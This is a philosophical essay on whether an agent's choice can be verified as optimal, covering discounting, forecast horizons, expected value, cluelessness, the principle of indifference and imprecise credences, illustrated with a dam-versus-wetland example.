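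Even if chance is real, the argument is about probabilities, not what actually happens. Two players who start with different coins will probably end up with different numbers of heads after a million tosses, although the starting coin explains hardly any of the difference. So Shiller's argument cannot show that the dam was in fact optimal, but it does support a claim about expected value, calculated from objective chances. If the distant future has nearly the same spread of chances on either option, the option with the better near-term prospect is better overall. For anyone who agrees with Hájek that there is no fact about what the rejected option would have led to, this claim about expected value is probably the best available replacement for the original one.

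### A bound on everything after a date

Planners can often avoid asking what the distant future will contain. They multiply value by a discount factor g, between 0 and 1, for every period of delay. With g = 0.9 per year, a unit of value one year away counts as 0.9 and a unit fifty years away as about 0.005.

Suppose that the value produced in any one period lies between 0 and R. Then everything after the first T periods is worth at most

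gᵀR + gᵀ⁺¹R + gᵀ⁺²R + … = gᵀ × R / (1 − g)

With R = 1, this gives:

| Discount factor (g) | Periods checked (T) | Most that everything later can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 50 | about 60 |
| 0.99 | 500 | about 0.66 |

The whole future can be worth at most R / (1 − g). With R = 1, that is 10 when g = 0.9 and 100 when g = 0.99. The first fifty periods cover nearly all of this maximum when g = 0.9 but leave out about 60 per cent of it when g = 0.99.

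The agent can use the bound to decide when to stop looking ahead. For each first action, it calculates the highest discounted value it could obtain over T periods by starting with that action. The action's full value, over all time, is at least this much, because later value cannot be negative, and at most this much plus the bound. So if one first action's T-period value exceeds every other's by more than the bound, that action is optimal, even if it yields nothing after period T and a rival yields R in every later period.

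Even if no action leads by that much, an agent that takes the action with the highest T-period value loses at most gᵀ × R / (1 − g) by not looking further. With g = 0.9 and fifty periods, its choice is within about 0.05 units of optimal, which for most purposes is as good as knowing that the choice is optimal.

Suppose the dam and the wetland yield 6 and 5 units a year, as the agent forecast, and no project on the river could yield less than 0 or more than 10. With g = 0.9, the dam's discounted lead after ten years is about 6.5 units, but ten years are not enough because later yields could favor the wetland by up to 35 units. If the forecasts remain 6 and 5, it takes 23 years for the dam's lead to exceed the most that the wetland could still gain on it. With g = 0.99, it takes 239 years.

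However, the test addresses only the problem of the unbounded future. It still relies on unobserved figures for the wetland and on the agent's own list of options.

This view fails completely if the maximum value a period can produce grows too quickly. If that maximum grows by 2 per cent a year and the discount factor g is 0.99, each year can be worth slightly more than the one before even after discounting, since 0.99 × 1.02 is about 1.01, and the sum has no upper limit.

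### Forecast horizons

Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like production and inventory, have studied how far ahead a planner must look. If planning for a finite number of periods gives the right first decision for a problem with no end, that number is called a solution horizon. It is also a forecast horizon if no data about later periods could make that decision suboptimal. In *Solution and Forecast Horizons for Infinite Horizon Nonhomogeneous Markov Decision Processes*, Cheevaprawatdomrong, Schochetman and colleagues (2005) point out that a solution horizon can exist even though a planner would need an infinite forecast to discover it, so only a forecast horizon lets a planner stop forecasting and be sure that the first decision is optimal.

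Early results gave this view some support. *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model* proves that, in discounted problems with finitely many situations and actions, any first decision that is optimal for a long enough planning period is also optimal for the endless problem. It also gives an upper bound on the length required. James Bean and Robert Smith extended this work in 1984 in *Conditions for the Existence of Planning Horizons*. They allowed costs to grow exponentially, within limits, and showed that some finite version of the problem always has a first decision that agrees with an optimal plan for the endless one. To show that a planning horizon exists, they also had to assume that the optimal plan eventually repeats in a cycle, in which case it is unique for almost all interest rates.

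Uniqueness matters because ties can make a forecast horizon impossible. Cheevaprawatdomrong and colleagues show this with an owner who is selling an asset, and a small change to their example makes the arithmetic simple. The owner has an offer of 1 today. In every later period, an offer of 2 arrives with probability one half, and otherwise no offer arrives. Keeping the asset costs 0.2 a period, and the discount factor is 0.8. Let W be the value of still owning the asset at the start of a later period, before the owner knows whether an offer will come. Then

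W = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−0.2 + 0.8W)

so W = 1.5. Turning down today's offer is worth −0.2 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1, exactly as much as accepting it. Now suppose that the cost of keeping the asset will rise slightly in period 1,000 and stay higher. Accepting today becomes the only optimal choice. If the cost will fall slightly instead, waiting becomes the only optimal choice. However far ahead the owner has looked, something just beyond the forecast could decide the matter. (In the original example, every later offer is at least 1, so an owner who waits can always take 1 next period. Waiting then stays optimal even if later costs rise, which is why the example here allows periods with no offer.)

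With this kind of failure, an owner who picks wrongly loses almost nothing, because a change in period 1,000 barely alters the discounted value of waiting. *Infinite horizon optimization* (1989) shows more generally that as the planning period gets longer, the cost of the best finite plan always approaches that of the best endless plan, but the plans themselves are guaranteed to converge only if a certain kind of optimal solution is unique. In problems with ties, then, a finite forecast can establish that a choice is nearly optimal even when it cannot establish that the choice is optimal.

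It can be hard to know in advance which kind of problem one has. Cheevaprawatdomrong and colleagues say that it is usually difficult, if not impossible, to establish that an optimal plan is unique. Their method does not require a unique optimal plan, and they prove that, for problems with a certain orderly structure, it finds a forecast horizon whenever finite data can settle the first decision. *Discovery of Optimal Solution Horizons in Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2019) describes a stopping rule that works even when rewards have no upper limit. The rule searches the possible futures beyond the forecast for one in which a different first action would be better, and certifies the original action if it finds none.

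Forecast horizons may also be short in practice. Federgruen and Tzur's *Minimal Forecast Horizons and a New Planning Procedure* includes a numerical study of lot sizing, the problem of when to order stock and how much. It found that the shortest sufficient forecast usually covered only a small number of orders. A full warehouse makes this month's order largely independent of demand in the distant future. But the examples in this literature mostly concern inventories, production and machine replacement, where the planner decides what counts as a cost. A factory's planner doesn't count the effects of the factory's orders on who is born, so never has to bound them.

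Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues show in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that when an agent has estimated its model of the world from data, planning over a shorter horizon than the true one can produce a better policy. This is a good practical reason to use a short horizon, but it gives no reassurance about the consequences beyond that horizon.

### Why later value should count for less

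Everything in the last two sections depends on discounting. This is easy to justify for money, since money in hand can earn interest, but much harder to justify for welfare. In 1928, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey called it ethically indefensible to count later enjoyments for less merely because they are later. If g = 0.9 per year, preventing one death today counts for as much as preventing about 194 deaths fifty years from now. The people who die then will have lives as real as ours, and it is hard to see what justifies giving their deaths so much less weight. A planner who discounts welfare just to make the sum finite makes the check possible by changing what counts as a good outcome.

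A different justification treats g as the probability that the agent survives each period. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, notes that it then makes sense to multiply later rewards by g for each period of delay. Later rewards count for less only because they are less likely to arrive, not because anyone's welfare matters less for being later. But the bound then limits only the expected value of later consequences, whereas if g is a moral weight, it limits the discounted value of what actually happens. The agent may in fact survive for ten thousand years, so the check would support a claim that the choice is optimal in expectation, but not that it is optimal in fact.

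Refusing to discount also causes problems. Hutter describes an agent that earns holidays by working. After √l consecutive days of work, it can take l days off, and each day off is worth 1 while each day of work is worth 0. An agent that will live for 110 days does best to work for 10 and rest for 100, and one that will live for 10,100 days does best to work for 100 and rest for 10,000. The longer the agent's life, the longer it should work before its holiday. As the lifetime grows without limit, the best action at each date is to work, so the agent works forever and earns nothing, which is the worst possible result. An agent that alternated two days of work with four days off would do far better.

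In the example, an observer who has watched the agent work for a hundred days without a holiday cannot tell from this whether it has an excellent plan for 10,100 days or will never take a holiday. Among plans that start with a single stretch of work, there is no best length, since a longer stretch always does better over a long enough life.

Using the average reward per day instead of the total does not solve the problem. An average over infinitely many days doesn't change when we alter a finite number of them, so an agent could waste its first thousand years and still count as optimal. Hutter also considers a horizon that grows with the agent's age, so that an agent k years old plans for about the next k years. He finds this appealing because people seem to plan roughly like that, but he is uncomfortable building in such a limit from the start. Such a limit makes planning manageable, but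 it doesn't show that later consequences don't matter.

### Events that erase an act's effects

If welfare does not lose importance with time, the case for ignoring consequences after some date has to rest on the factual claim that the difference an act makes does not last. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney 2023) models how long that difference might last to test longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how we might affect the very long-run future.

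Tarsney compares two ways of spending a million dollars, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper. Public health programmes in poorer countries would produce an expected 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics might prevent an existential catastrophe, and so make a difference that persists. Tarsney calls events that would wipe out such a difference exogenous nullifying events. They can be negative, such as a later catastrophe that destroys the civilisation the research had saved, or positive, such as a recovery that would have restored civilisation even without the research. After either kind of event, the world is in the same broad state as it would have been without the research.

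Suppose these events arrive at a constant rate r per year. The probability that a difference still exists after t years is e⁻ʳᵗ, which acts as a discount factor. A difference worth v a year has an expected total value of v / r, so at a rate of 1 per cent a year it is worth as much as one that lasts exactly a hundred years. Tarsney also considers a civilisation that spreads through space, whose value grows with the cube of time. If its value after t years is c × t³, the expected total is 6c / r⁴. Halving r doubles the expected total in the steady case and multiplies it by sixteen in the expanding one. A cut-off that is late enough for the steady case may therefore be far too early for the expanding one.

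The model concerns broad and lasting states, such as whether there is a civilisation. An earthquake that would ruin either a dam or a restored wetland would erase the difference between them in the valley, but not the difference in who had been born because of the choice, so it would not count as a nullifying event for the total consequences. Anyone using the model to defend Moore's assumption needs to find events that return the value of the whole world to what it would have been under the other choice.

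The conclusions are also sensitive to small doubts about r. Tarsney reports that longtermism mostly survives the test, but that much of the expected value of trying to influence the far future may come from very small probabilities of astronomical payoffs. The steady case shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent confident that r is 1 per cent a year and gives the remaining 1 per cent to a rate a thousand times lower. For a difference worth 1 unit a year, the likely rate contributes 0.99 × 100 = 99 units to the expected total, and the unlikely one contributes 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 units. About 91 per cent of the expected value therefore depends on a rate the agent thinks very unlikely. The agent's credence in that rate would have to fall to about one in a thousand before the likely rate accounted for half of the expected value.

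## The view that the estimate, not the outcome, should be checked

Shiller and Tarsney both compare the expected values of options instead of their actual results. Many consequentialists think this is the right comparison even when the distant future isn't a concern. In their view, an agent chose well if its option was optimal in expectation. Feldman, who rejects this reply to the sceptic, finds versions of it in Richard Brandt, J. J. C. Smart, Frank Jackson and Bart Gruzalski. If they are right, a choice can be checked without waiting for its consequences or finding out what a rejected option would have led to, because everything that makes the choice good or bad is already settled when the agent chooses.

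### A good bet that loses

Suppose an agent can take a bet that wins 30 units with probability 0.8 and loses 20 with probability 0.2. The expected value of the bet is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 20 = 20, and declining is worth 0. The agent takes the bet and loses. Declining would have been better, so its choice was not in fact optimal. But an agent that took the same bet and won had the same information and made the same choice, so it would be strange to praise one agent's judgement and criticise the other's.

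If we swap the two probabilities, the expected value falls to −10. One in five agents who take this bet will still win, but winning doesn't make the bet sensible.

Someone can learn about the quality of a decision from its result only if she doesn't already know the odds. If she thinks the agent was equally likely to have taken the good bet or the bad one, and then sees the agent win, her credence that it took the good one should rise from 0.5 to 0.8. A good result is therefore evidence that the decision was good, but weaker evidence than the odds themselves.

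Luck can also affect whether an agent picks the option with the highest expected value. Feldman describes a doctor who has been drinking, keeps getting his sums wrong and finally hands over the first bottle of pills in his drawer. By chance, these pills have the highest expected value on the evidence in his manuals. Another doctor does the same kind of calculation carefully and checks it twice, but prescribes the wrong treatment because a burst of solar radiation has upset his calculator. Feldman uses the two cases to show that maximising expected value is not the same as being free of blame. They also show that "checking the estimate" could mean checking whether the option really had the highest expected value or whether the agent reasoned well in choosing it. If we are deciding whether to trust a doctor with the next patient, we mostly want to know how he reasoned.

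### Why unforeseeable effects drop out

An agent's choice has a vast number of later effects, and their expected value could in principle be anything. Greaves argues that the expected value of the unforeseeable effects makes no difference to how the options compare. She counts an effect as foreseeable if the agent has clear overall reason to think it more likely on one option than on another, even if it is very unlikely on both, and as unforeseeable otherwise.

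Take an unforeseeable effect of the choice between the dam and the wetland, such as whether a certain dictator comes to power in three hundred years. Call the future without him E₁ and the future with him E₂. Let p be the agent's credence that the dam would lead to E₁ and the wetland to E₂, and let q be its credence that it would be the other way round. (If he would come to power on both options or on neither, he makes no difference to the comparison.) The dictator then adds this much to the dam's expected lead:

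p × (V(E₁) − V(E₂)) + q × (V(E₂) − V(E₁)) = (p − q) × (V(E₁) − V(E₂))

If p equals q, this is zero, however terrible the dictator. Greaves thinks a rational agent must have equal credences here, because it has no reason to expect the effect to go one way rather than the other. The same holds for every other unforeseeable effect, so only foreseeable effects contribute to the difference in expected value.

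The dam's expected lead over the wetland is therefore still 10 units, even though the random walk gave it a probability of only about 0.504 of actually being better after a million later effects. That probability does not measure the size of the expected lead. A lead of 10 still matters when the later effects typically differ by a thousand. As the MIT OpenCourseWare handout on Lenman points out, a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. If each unit is a life, the agent still has a reason worth ten lives to build the dam.

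But the argument works only if p and q are exactly equal. If the dictator would cause a billion units of harm, a difference of one in a hundred million between p and q is worth 10 units, which is the dam's entire lead.

### The colour of a book

Lenman objects that this reasoning depends on the principle of indifference, under which you should have equal credence in mutually exclusive possibilities if your evidence gives you no more reason to believe one than another. Greaves agrees that her argument needs something like it. Without it, we could not criticise an agent that admitted it had no reason to favour the dam but still had a credence of 0.9 that the dam would prevent the dictator and 0.1 that the wetland would.

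The principle can contradict itself. Suppose you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf and that every cover is a single colour. You have no evidence about whether the book is red, so your credence that it is red should be ½. But if you divide the possibilities into red, blue, green, yellow and "some other colour", that credence should be ⅕. By the first method, your credences in blue and green should also be ½ each, so the three add up to more than 1.

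One might restrict the principle to natural ways of dividing up the possibilities. Greaves doubts that colours have one, since counting turquoise as a separate colour is no more natural than counting it as a kind of blue. Continuous quantities are often harder. Suppose the agent knows only that silt will fill the dam's reservoir in between 10 and 20 years. If it spreads its credence evenly over the years, the probability that the reservoir fills within 15 years is ½. But it could also describe its ignorance in terms of speed, since the silt will take up between 5 and 10 per cent of the reservoir each year. If it spreads its credence evenly over the speeds, the probability is ⅔. Neither description looks more natural than the other.

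Many philosophers have given up the principle because of problems like these. Greaves thinks they have gone too far. The paradoxes show that the unrestricted principle is false, but a restricted version could still be true, since nearly every true principle is a special case of some false generalisation. If you know only that someone is about to toss a coin, any credence in heads other than ½ seems arbitrary. She adds that medical trials depend on similar reasoning. To say how likely it is that a treatment works, a statistician needs a prior, a set of probabilities held before seeing the evidence, and the standard choice is a flat one that favours no possibility over another.

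The medical comparison gives her less support than the coin does. Suppose two statisticians estimate a treatment's cure rate before a trial. One starts with a flat prior over the possible rates and expects the treatment to cure 50 per cent of patients. The other starts out as pessimistic as if she had already seen ten failures, and expects about 8 per cent. If the treatment then cures 700 of 1,000 patients, they will expect about 70 and 69 per cent, so their priors hardly matter any more. No trial will ever test whether the dam leads to a dictator, so that estimate depends entirely on the prior.

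Greaves's better argument is that stories about unforeseeable effects come in matching pairs. Moving your hand to the left might disturb the air and eventually cause a hurricane in Bangladesh, then an uprising, then democratic reforms, but it is exactly as plausible that keeping your hand still would do so. This pairing also seems to avoid the problem with the book. Red's share changed because we divided "not red" into several colours and left red whole. If somebody divides the story about moving your hand into ten versions, the story about keeping it still divides into ten matching versions, so the two remain equal. Greaves admits that nobody yet knows how to state the restricted principle in general, and she relies on the intuition that it clearly applies here. That does seem clear for the hand example, but a dam and a wetland differ in many lasting ways, so some stories about one may have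 no exact match in stories about the other.

Some consequentialists try to do without the principle. They say that the dam's foreseeable benefits are a reason to build it and that Lenman has offered no reason not to, so the agent can keep its estimate. This is a fair reply to someone who merely says "but who knows?". However, an expected value over all consequences requires values for p and q, and leaving the dictator out of the calculation has the same effect as setting them equal.

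Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, concedes more to Lenman. She agrees that we cannot predict the long-term consequences of our actions, and thinks we cannot defend the principle of indifference independently. But she argues that practical rationality requires the principle, so anyone who abandons it has to abandon all of rationality, not just consequentialism. This seems right about everyday choices. Someone who goes out to buy a sandwich has no evidence that going out is less likely to start a war than staying in. Mason suggests that we treat the principle as P. F. Strawson treated induction, which is reasoning from what we have observed to what we haven't. Strawson thought that relying on induction is part of being rational, so it needs no further justification.

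Unrestricted induction also contradicts itself, which makes the comparison closer than it may look. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with an invented colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so induction predicts that emeralds first examined in 2100 or later will be green and also that they will be blue. Few people conclude that they should stop using induction. Still, if Mason is right, whoever checks the dam must assume that p equals q. The agent may be entirely reasonable to assume this, but the check hasn't established it.

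### Whether expected values are harder to find

Feldman objects that moving to expected value makes the agent's task harder. Finding the option that is actually optimal already takes roughly the knowledge on Moore's list. To find the option that is optimal in expectation, the agent must know its options, every possible outcome of each one, and each outcome's value and probability on the evidence. It must then multiply each value by its probability and add up the results for each option. Feldman calls the first task daunting and the second "double-daunting".

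Feldman imagines a real doctor in Dr. Jill's position trying to follow the procedure. Even if she could list her million or more options, she would then have to list the outcomes of each, and Feldman takes an outcome to be a complete way the world might turn out. In one outcome, the patient buys aspirin, loses the bottle, takes Tylenol instead, and feels so much better by morning that he and his wife conceive a child. The child grows up to be as bad as Hitler and sends millions of Episcopalians to concentration camps, but one of the prisoners would otherwise have become even worse than Hitler. Feldman doubts that the doctor has any number in mind for the value or probability of this outcome, since she has never thought about it.

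Greaves replies in a footnote that Feldman has set the agent an unnecessary task. The agent can know which of two acts has the higher expected value, and by how much, without knowing the expected value of either. Suppose everything apart from the foreseeable effects of the two projects has an expected value of X, whichever project goes ahead. The dam then has an expected value of X + 60 and the wetland X + 50. X cancels when we subtract, so the agent can know that the dam's expected value is higher by 10 even if it has no idea what X is. Likewise, the doctor can ignore the Episcopalians if prescribing something else is just as likely to doom them.

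This is a good reply, but it works only if X is the same for both options, which the indifference argument was meant to show. Greaves therefore cannot use the reply against someone who rejects that argument. It also doesn't shorten the list of options.

Smart accepted that people often cannot give numerical probabilities, and he was content with imprecise methods or even with tossing a penny. Feldman also asks why, if rough methods are good enough for finding the act with the highest expected value, they are not good enough for finding the act with the best actual results. His own example of Dr. Jill seems to show why. Even with rough methods, the two aims lead her to different treatments. A guess at the best actual treatment has to be A or C, either of which may kill her patient, whereas B has the highest expected value on a rough estimate.

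Feldman thinks calculating expected values can make sense when there are only a few options, someone has published the success rates and side effects, and there is no hurry. He considers such cases rare. They are also the cases where someone else could most easily check the calculation.

### Large stakes and repeated choices

On Greaves's argument, if everything else balances, a foreseeable lead of one unit settles the choice as surely as a lead of a million. Cowen (2006), in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, thinks that size matters. His first example is a terrorist who is about to set off a nuclear bomb in Manhattan. Stopping the terrorist will save millions of lives, but it will also change who is born later, perhaps producing another Hitler. Cowen thinks we obviously have enough reason to stop the bomb anyway. The long-run prospects also look worse if it goes off,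 since it might encourage further attacks or cause wider panic.

Cowen adds an argument for people who think the long run can't be estimated. If we are that uncertain about the future, we must allow some chance that it will be short, perhaps because an asteroid will soon hit the Earth. Suppose the bomb would kill two million people and the chance of such an asteroid is one in a million. Then this possibility alone gives stopping the bomb an expected value of two lives. If everything else is incalculable, Cowen says, the short future should decide the matter. But an incalculable quantity is not the same as zero, so we need a reason to leave it out of the sum. If we have one, the argument works for tiny benefits as well as for saving Manhattan.

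Cowen's reason for treating small benefits differently comes from one of Lenman's cases, in which the Allies must choose between two beaches for the D-Day landings. One beach is probably much better than the other, but nobody knows which. The Allies do know that landing at beach A will break a dog's leg. Lenman thinks it absurd to give the dog much weight when so much else depends on the choice. Cowen explains this intuition with what he calls the Principle of Roughness, which he says many people hold but does not defend. For example, if you judge Mozart and Beethoven to be roughly equal as composers, and someone then discovers a pleasant two-minute piano piece by Beethoven, you need not conclude that Beethoven was better. You would if they discovered fifty symphonies as good as his Fifth. Cowen then replaces the dog with a hundred civilians who will die if the Allies land at beach A. Now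 it seems obvious that they should land at beach B, even though they still don't know which beach is better for defeating Hitler.

On the standard definition of expected value, the dog should decide the matter too if the beaches are otherwise exactly equal. Anyone who disagrees has to say that the beaches are only roughly equal, so that only a large enough lead can break the tie. Cowen gives no threshold and places big and small events on a continuum, so we cannot tell from his argument whether the dam's 10 units are enough.

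Cowen is more convincing about cases in which the agent knows a little about what matters most. Suppose beach A would be better for the invasion if there were a windstorm, which is unlikely at that time of year, and otherwise nobody knows which beach is better. The Allies should then choose beach A, other things being equal. Even the best choice may be very unlikely to turn out right. He imagines a political view that has a 2 per cent chance of being correct, while each of its rivals has 1.5 per cent.

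Lenman would ask why anyone who cares about actual results should make such bets. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare handout, he thinks consequentialists can recommend choosing by expected value only if doing so actually produces the best results, and he has already argued that we are clueless about whether it does. The handout suggests there may be other reasons to judge acts by their expected value, such as that doing so better reflects what morality is about. In *Clues for consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) answers Lenman more directly, arguing from statistical theory that we have good reason to believe certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and so to recommend strategies based on them.

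A simple calculation shows how a pattern can succeed where a single act cannot. Suppose agents face many choices like the one on the river. Each time, one option has a foreseeable lead of 10, and the later effects add or subtract an amount whose typical size is 1,000. If the later effects of different choices are independent, then over N choices the total lead is 10 × N, but the typical size of the later effects grows only to 1,000 × √N. The probability that always taking the option with the foreseeable lead does better in fact than always taking the other is therefore about Φ(0.01 × √N):

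| Number of choices (N) | Total foreseeable lead | Typical size of all later effects | Probability that the pattern does better in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.504 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.84 |
| 40,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 | 0.98 |

Even someone who cares only about actual results has a reason to follow the pattern, provided that enough people follow it often enough. If the later effects are typically ten times larger, it takes a hundred times as many choices to reach the same probability. The calculation also assumes that the choices have no later effect in common. If every dam makes a war over water slightly more likely, building more dams increases that risk instead of averaging it out. The result applies only to the series as a whole, and each of the 40,000 choices still has a probability of only about 0.504 of having actually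 been better.

### What the agent leaves out of its model

If the agent's defenders judge its choices by expected value, they no longer need to observe the whole future or the results of rejected options. They must instead defend the agent's probabilities and the model that determines which possibilities are assigned probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage discussed the problem of the model in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He used "small world" for a simplified description of a decision, with only a few possible states and outcomes, and "grand world" for one that includes every distinction that could matter to the person choosing.

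The agent on the river might have reached its forecasts of 60 and 50 with a small world that distinguishes only wet decades from dry ones:

| | Wet decade (0.5) | Dry decade (0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 70 | 50 | **60** |
| Wetland | 50 | 50 | **50** |

Now suppose there is also a probability of 0.4, whatever the weather, that the river carries a lot of silt, and that heavy silt would cost the dam 30 units. A finer model then has four states:

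| | Wet, light silt (0.3) | Wet, heavy silt (0.2) | Dry, light silt (0.3) | Dry, heavy silt (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 70 | 40 | 50 | 20 | **48** |
| Wetland | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | **50** |

The dam is the best option in the first table and the worse one in the second. The first table's mistake is in its values. Its arithmetic is correct, and so are its probabilities for the weather, which are the same in both tables. In a wet decade the dam is worth 70 only if there is little silt, and its expected value across light and heavy silt is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58. In a dry decade its expected value is 38. With 58 and 38 in place of 70 and 50, the first table would also have given the dam 48, but nobody could have worked out those figures without considering silt.

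The second table may be too coarse as well. If a sluice gate could flush out most of the silt, so that a heavy load reduced the dam's value by only 10 units, the dam's expected value would be 60 − 0.4 × 10 = 56, again the highest. A small world is certain to give the right answer if its values and probabilities agree with those of the grand world, but nobody can write down the grand world to compare them. Savage thought it ridiculous to demand that people make every decision in such detail. He could not give criteria for choosing a good small world and suspected that the choice depends on judgement and experience that no one can turn into precise rules.

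A choice is therefore "optimal in expectation" only relative to a particular model and a particular set of probabilities. Given the first table, anyone can quickly verify that the dam comes out ahead. A critic can show that the table is inadequate by finding one missing distinction that changes the ranking, such as the silt, but to show that it is adequate, the agent's defenders would have to rule out every such distinction, including those nobody has thought of.

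## The view that often no option is best even by the estimate

An agent that has listed every possibility it can think of still has to give each one a probability. Greaves's indifference argument applies to possibilities where the reasons on each side match exactly. When they don't match, the agent's evidence may fit many different sets of probabilities. If the dam has the higher expected value under some of these sets and the wetland under others, it is hard to see what could make either optimal in expectation.

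### Reasons that do not match

Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. It arises between two options when

1. there are specific reasons to think that the later effects of one option would tend to be much better;
2. there are also specific reasons to think that the later effects of the other would tend to be much better;
3. it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly, mostly on estimates of how many deaths of children under five the nets prevent. In her lecture slides, Greaves supposes that $3,000 saves one child, which gives about 60 years of healthy life at $50 a year. But the child will probably grow up and have children, and a fall in child mortality changes how many children other parents decide to have. A larger population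 might speed up economic growth or use up scarce resources. Foreign-funded health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own. Greaves thinks these effects together almost certainly matter more than the 60 years, but that we don't know whether they are good or bad overall, perhaps not even in expectation.

The arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that it has too few rely on different evidence and may differ in strength, unlike the hurricane stories about moving a hand and keeping it still, which were mirror images. Greaves says that no plausible principle requires equal credence in a claim and its denial whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

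The agent on the river could easily face the same problem. A dam might make a war over water less likely by storing water for droughts, or more likely by giving one country control of the flow. Suppose the war would do 5,000 units of harm, and reasonable estimates of the dam's effect on the probability of war range from a decrease of one percentage point to an increase of one. The dam's expected lead of 10 units then becomes a range from −40 to 60.

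Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. The distinction is hard to apply to ordinary acts. Helping an old lady across the road makes it slightly more likely that she lives another ten years, and there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad from that. These reasons are weak, but the indifference argument works only if the probabilities are exactly equal. If nearly every act that affects other people is like this, the argument applies to little beyond acts such as moving a hand. Greaves herself thinks that complex cases are everywhere, and her examples include going to war, choosing a degree and giving up caffeine.

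### A set of probabilities

An agent in this position can be described as having imprecise credences, which means that a set of probability functions represents its beliefs, instead of a single one. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, give two reasons for this description: any exact number would be arbitrary and would misdescribe how unsure many people are, and poor evidence is compatible with a wide range of probability functions.

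An agent with imprecise credences has an expected value for each option on each probability function in its set. Kollin and colleagues compare options by a unanimity rule. Option a beats option b if and only if

- EV(a) is at least as high as EV(b) on every function in the set, and
- EV(a) is higher than EV(b) on at least one of them.

The agent may choose any option that no other option beats.

They apply the rule to a case adapted from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. A donor must choose between the malaria charity and one that grants wishes to critically ill children. The choice affects a child who might get malaria, a child who might get a wish, and future generations, who will do badly if the world runs out of resources.

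| | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future, if resources run out | Future, if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish charity | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

If the donor gives to the wish charity, the probability that resources run out is 0.3. If the donor gives to the malaria charity, it is some number p between 0.3 and 0.8, since saving lives may increase the population. So

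EV(wish charity) = 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6

EV(malaria charity) = 10 + p × (−100) + (1 − p) × 50 = 60 − 150p

The malaria charity's expected value therefore runs from −60 (when p is 0.8) to 15 (when p is 0.3). It is higher than the wish charity's when p is below 0.36 and lower when p is above that. Neither charity beats the other, and the donor may choose either.

The two charities are not tied, because if they were, any small improvement to one should settle the choice. If the wish charity granted three wishes instead of one, its expected value would rise to 8, but the donor still could not say which charity was better. For the malaria charity to beat the wish charity, its benefit to the first child would have to be at least 76 instead of 10. Cowen claims that only a large enough benefit can decide between roughly equal options, but does not specify how large. Imprecise credences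 give a threshold, though it depends on the limits of the set of credences.

### What a checker could show

Suppose a checker has the donor's whole set of probability functions and can follow the arithmetic. To show that the donor was permitted to choose the malaria charity, the checker only has to find one function that gives it the higher expected value, such as the one with p = 0.3. But the wish charity passes the same test at p = 0.8, so passing shows that no rival beats the chosen option without showing that the option was optimal, even in expectation.

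The checker must also accept the limits of the set. If p could be no higher than 0.35, the malaria charity would have an expected value of at least 7.5 and would beat the wish charity outright. Raising the limit to 0.37 would make both permissible. It is hard to believe that anyone has evidence about population and resources precise enough to justify one limit over the other.

Greaves considers other rules, but they don't help the checker. A stricter rule permits an option only if no other option does better on any function, which would forbid both charities. On the rule she finds most promising, it is indeterminate whether either is permissible. She likes this result because it might explain why such choices feel uncomfortable, whereas people who know that two options are equally good can happily pick one at random.

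During the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (August 2026), critics proposed ways to draw more conclusions from the set of probability functions. The forum serves effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find out how to do the most good with their time and money. Elliott Thornley's entry considered choosing at random between options. Suppose a dam is worth 10 and a wetland 0 on one probability function, these values are reversed on another, and a compromise is worth 4 on both. Neither the dam nor the wetland beats the compromise on both functions, but tossing a coin between them does, because its expected value is 5 on each. So an option that is not best on any function can lose to a random choice between other options, even if no single option beats it on every function.

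Thornley's argument gives a checker another way to refute the claim that a choice was optimal in expectation, but little help in verifying it. One of the competition's judges, in comments published in Aldred's *Results* (2026), called being uniquely best on one function "a very thin form of support", because the same option may look terrible on another.

Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objected that the unanimity rule lets one function that ranks the options differently overrule all the others, and proposed that one option can be better than another to a degree. According to the judges, one of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by half the sum of their widths. In the charity case, the midpoints are −22.5 and 6, and half the widths are 37.5 and 0. The wish charity is therefore better to a degree of 28.5 / 37.5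 = 0.76, which most people would not expect. The formula also makes the limits of the set matter more, since moving either limit moves the midpoint. One judge thought these limits are "hopelessly fuzzy" in practice, so we could not even say to what degree an option is better.

### Settling on one number

Defenders of precise credences, as Greaves describes them, say that a rational agent settles on a single credence for each possibility, by whatever means, and then chooses the option with the highest expected value. Another agent with the same evidence may settle on different credences and choose differently. Both can still be guided by consequences, and neither has a rational basis for discomfort. Greaves allows that this view may be correct. She also notes that people choose jobs and degrees every day on inconclusive arguments without much distress. Perhaps would-be donors are too troubled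 by the need for an arbitrary choice, or perhaps she has misdiagnosed what troubles them.

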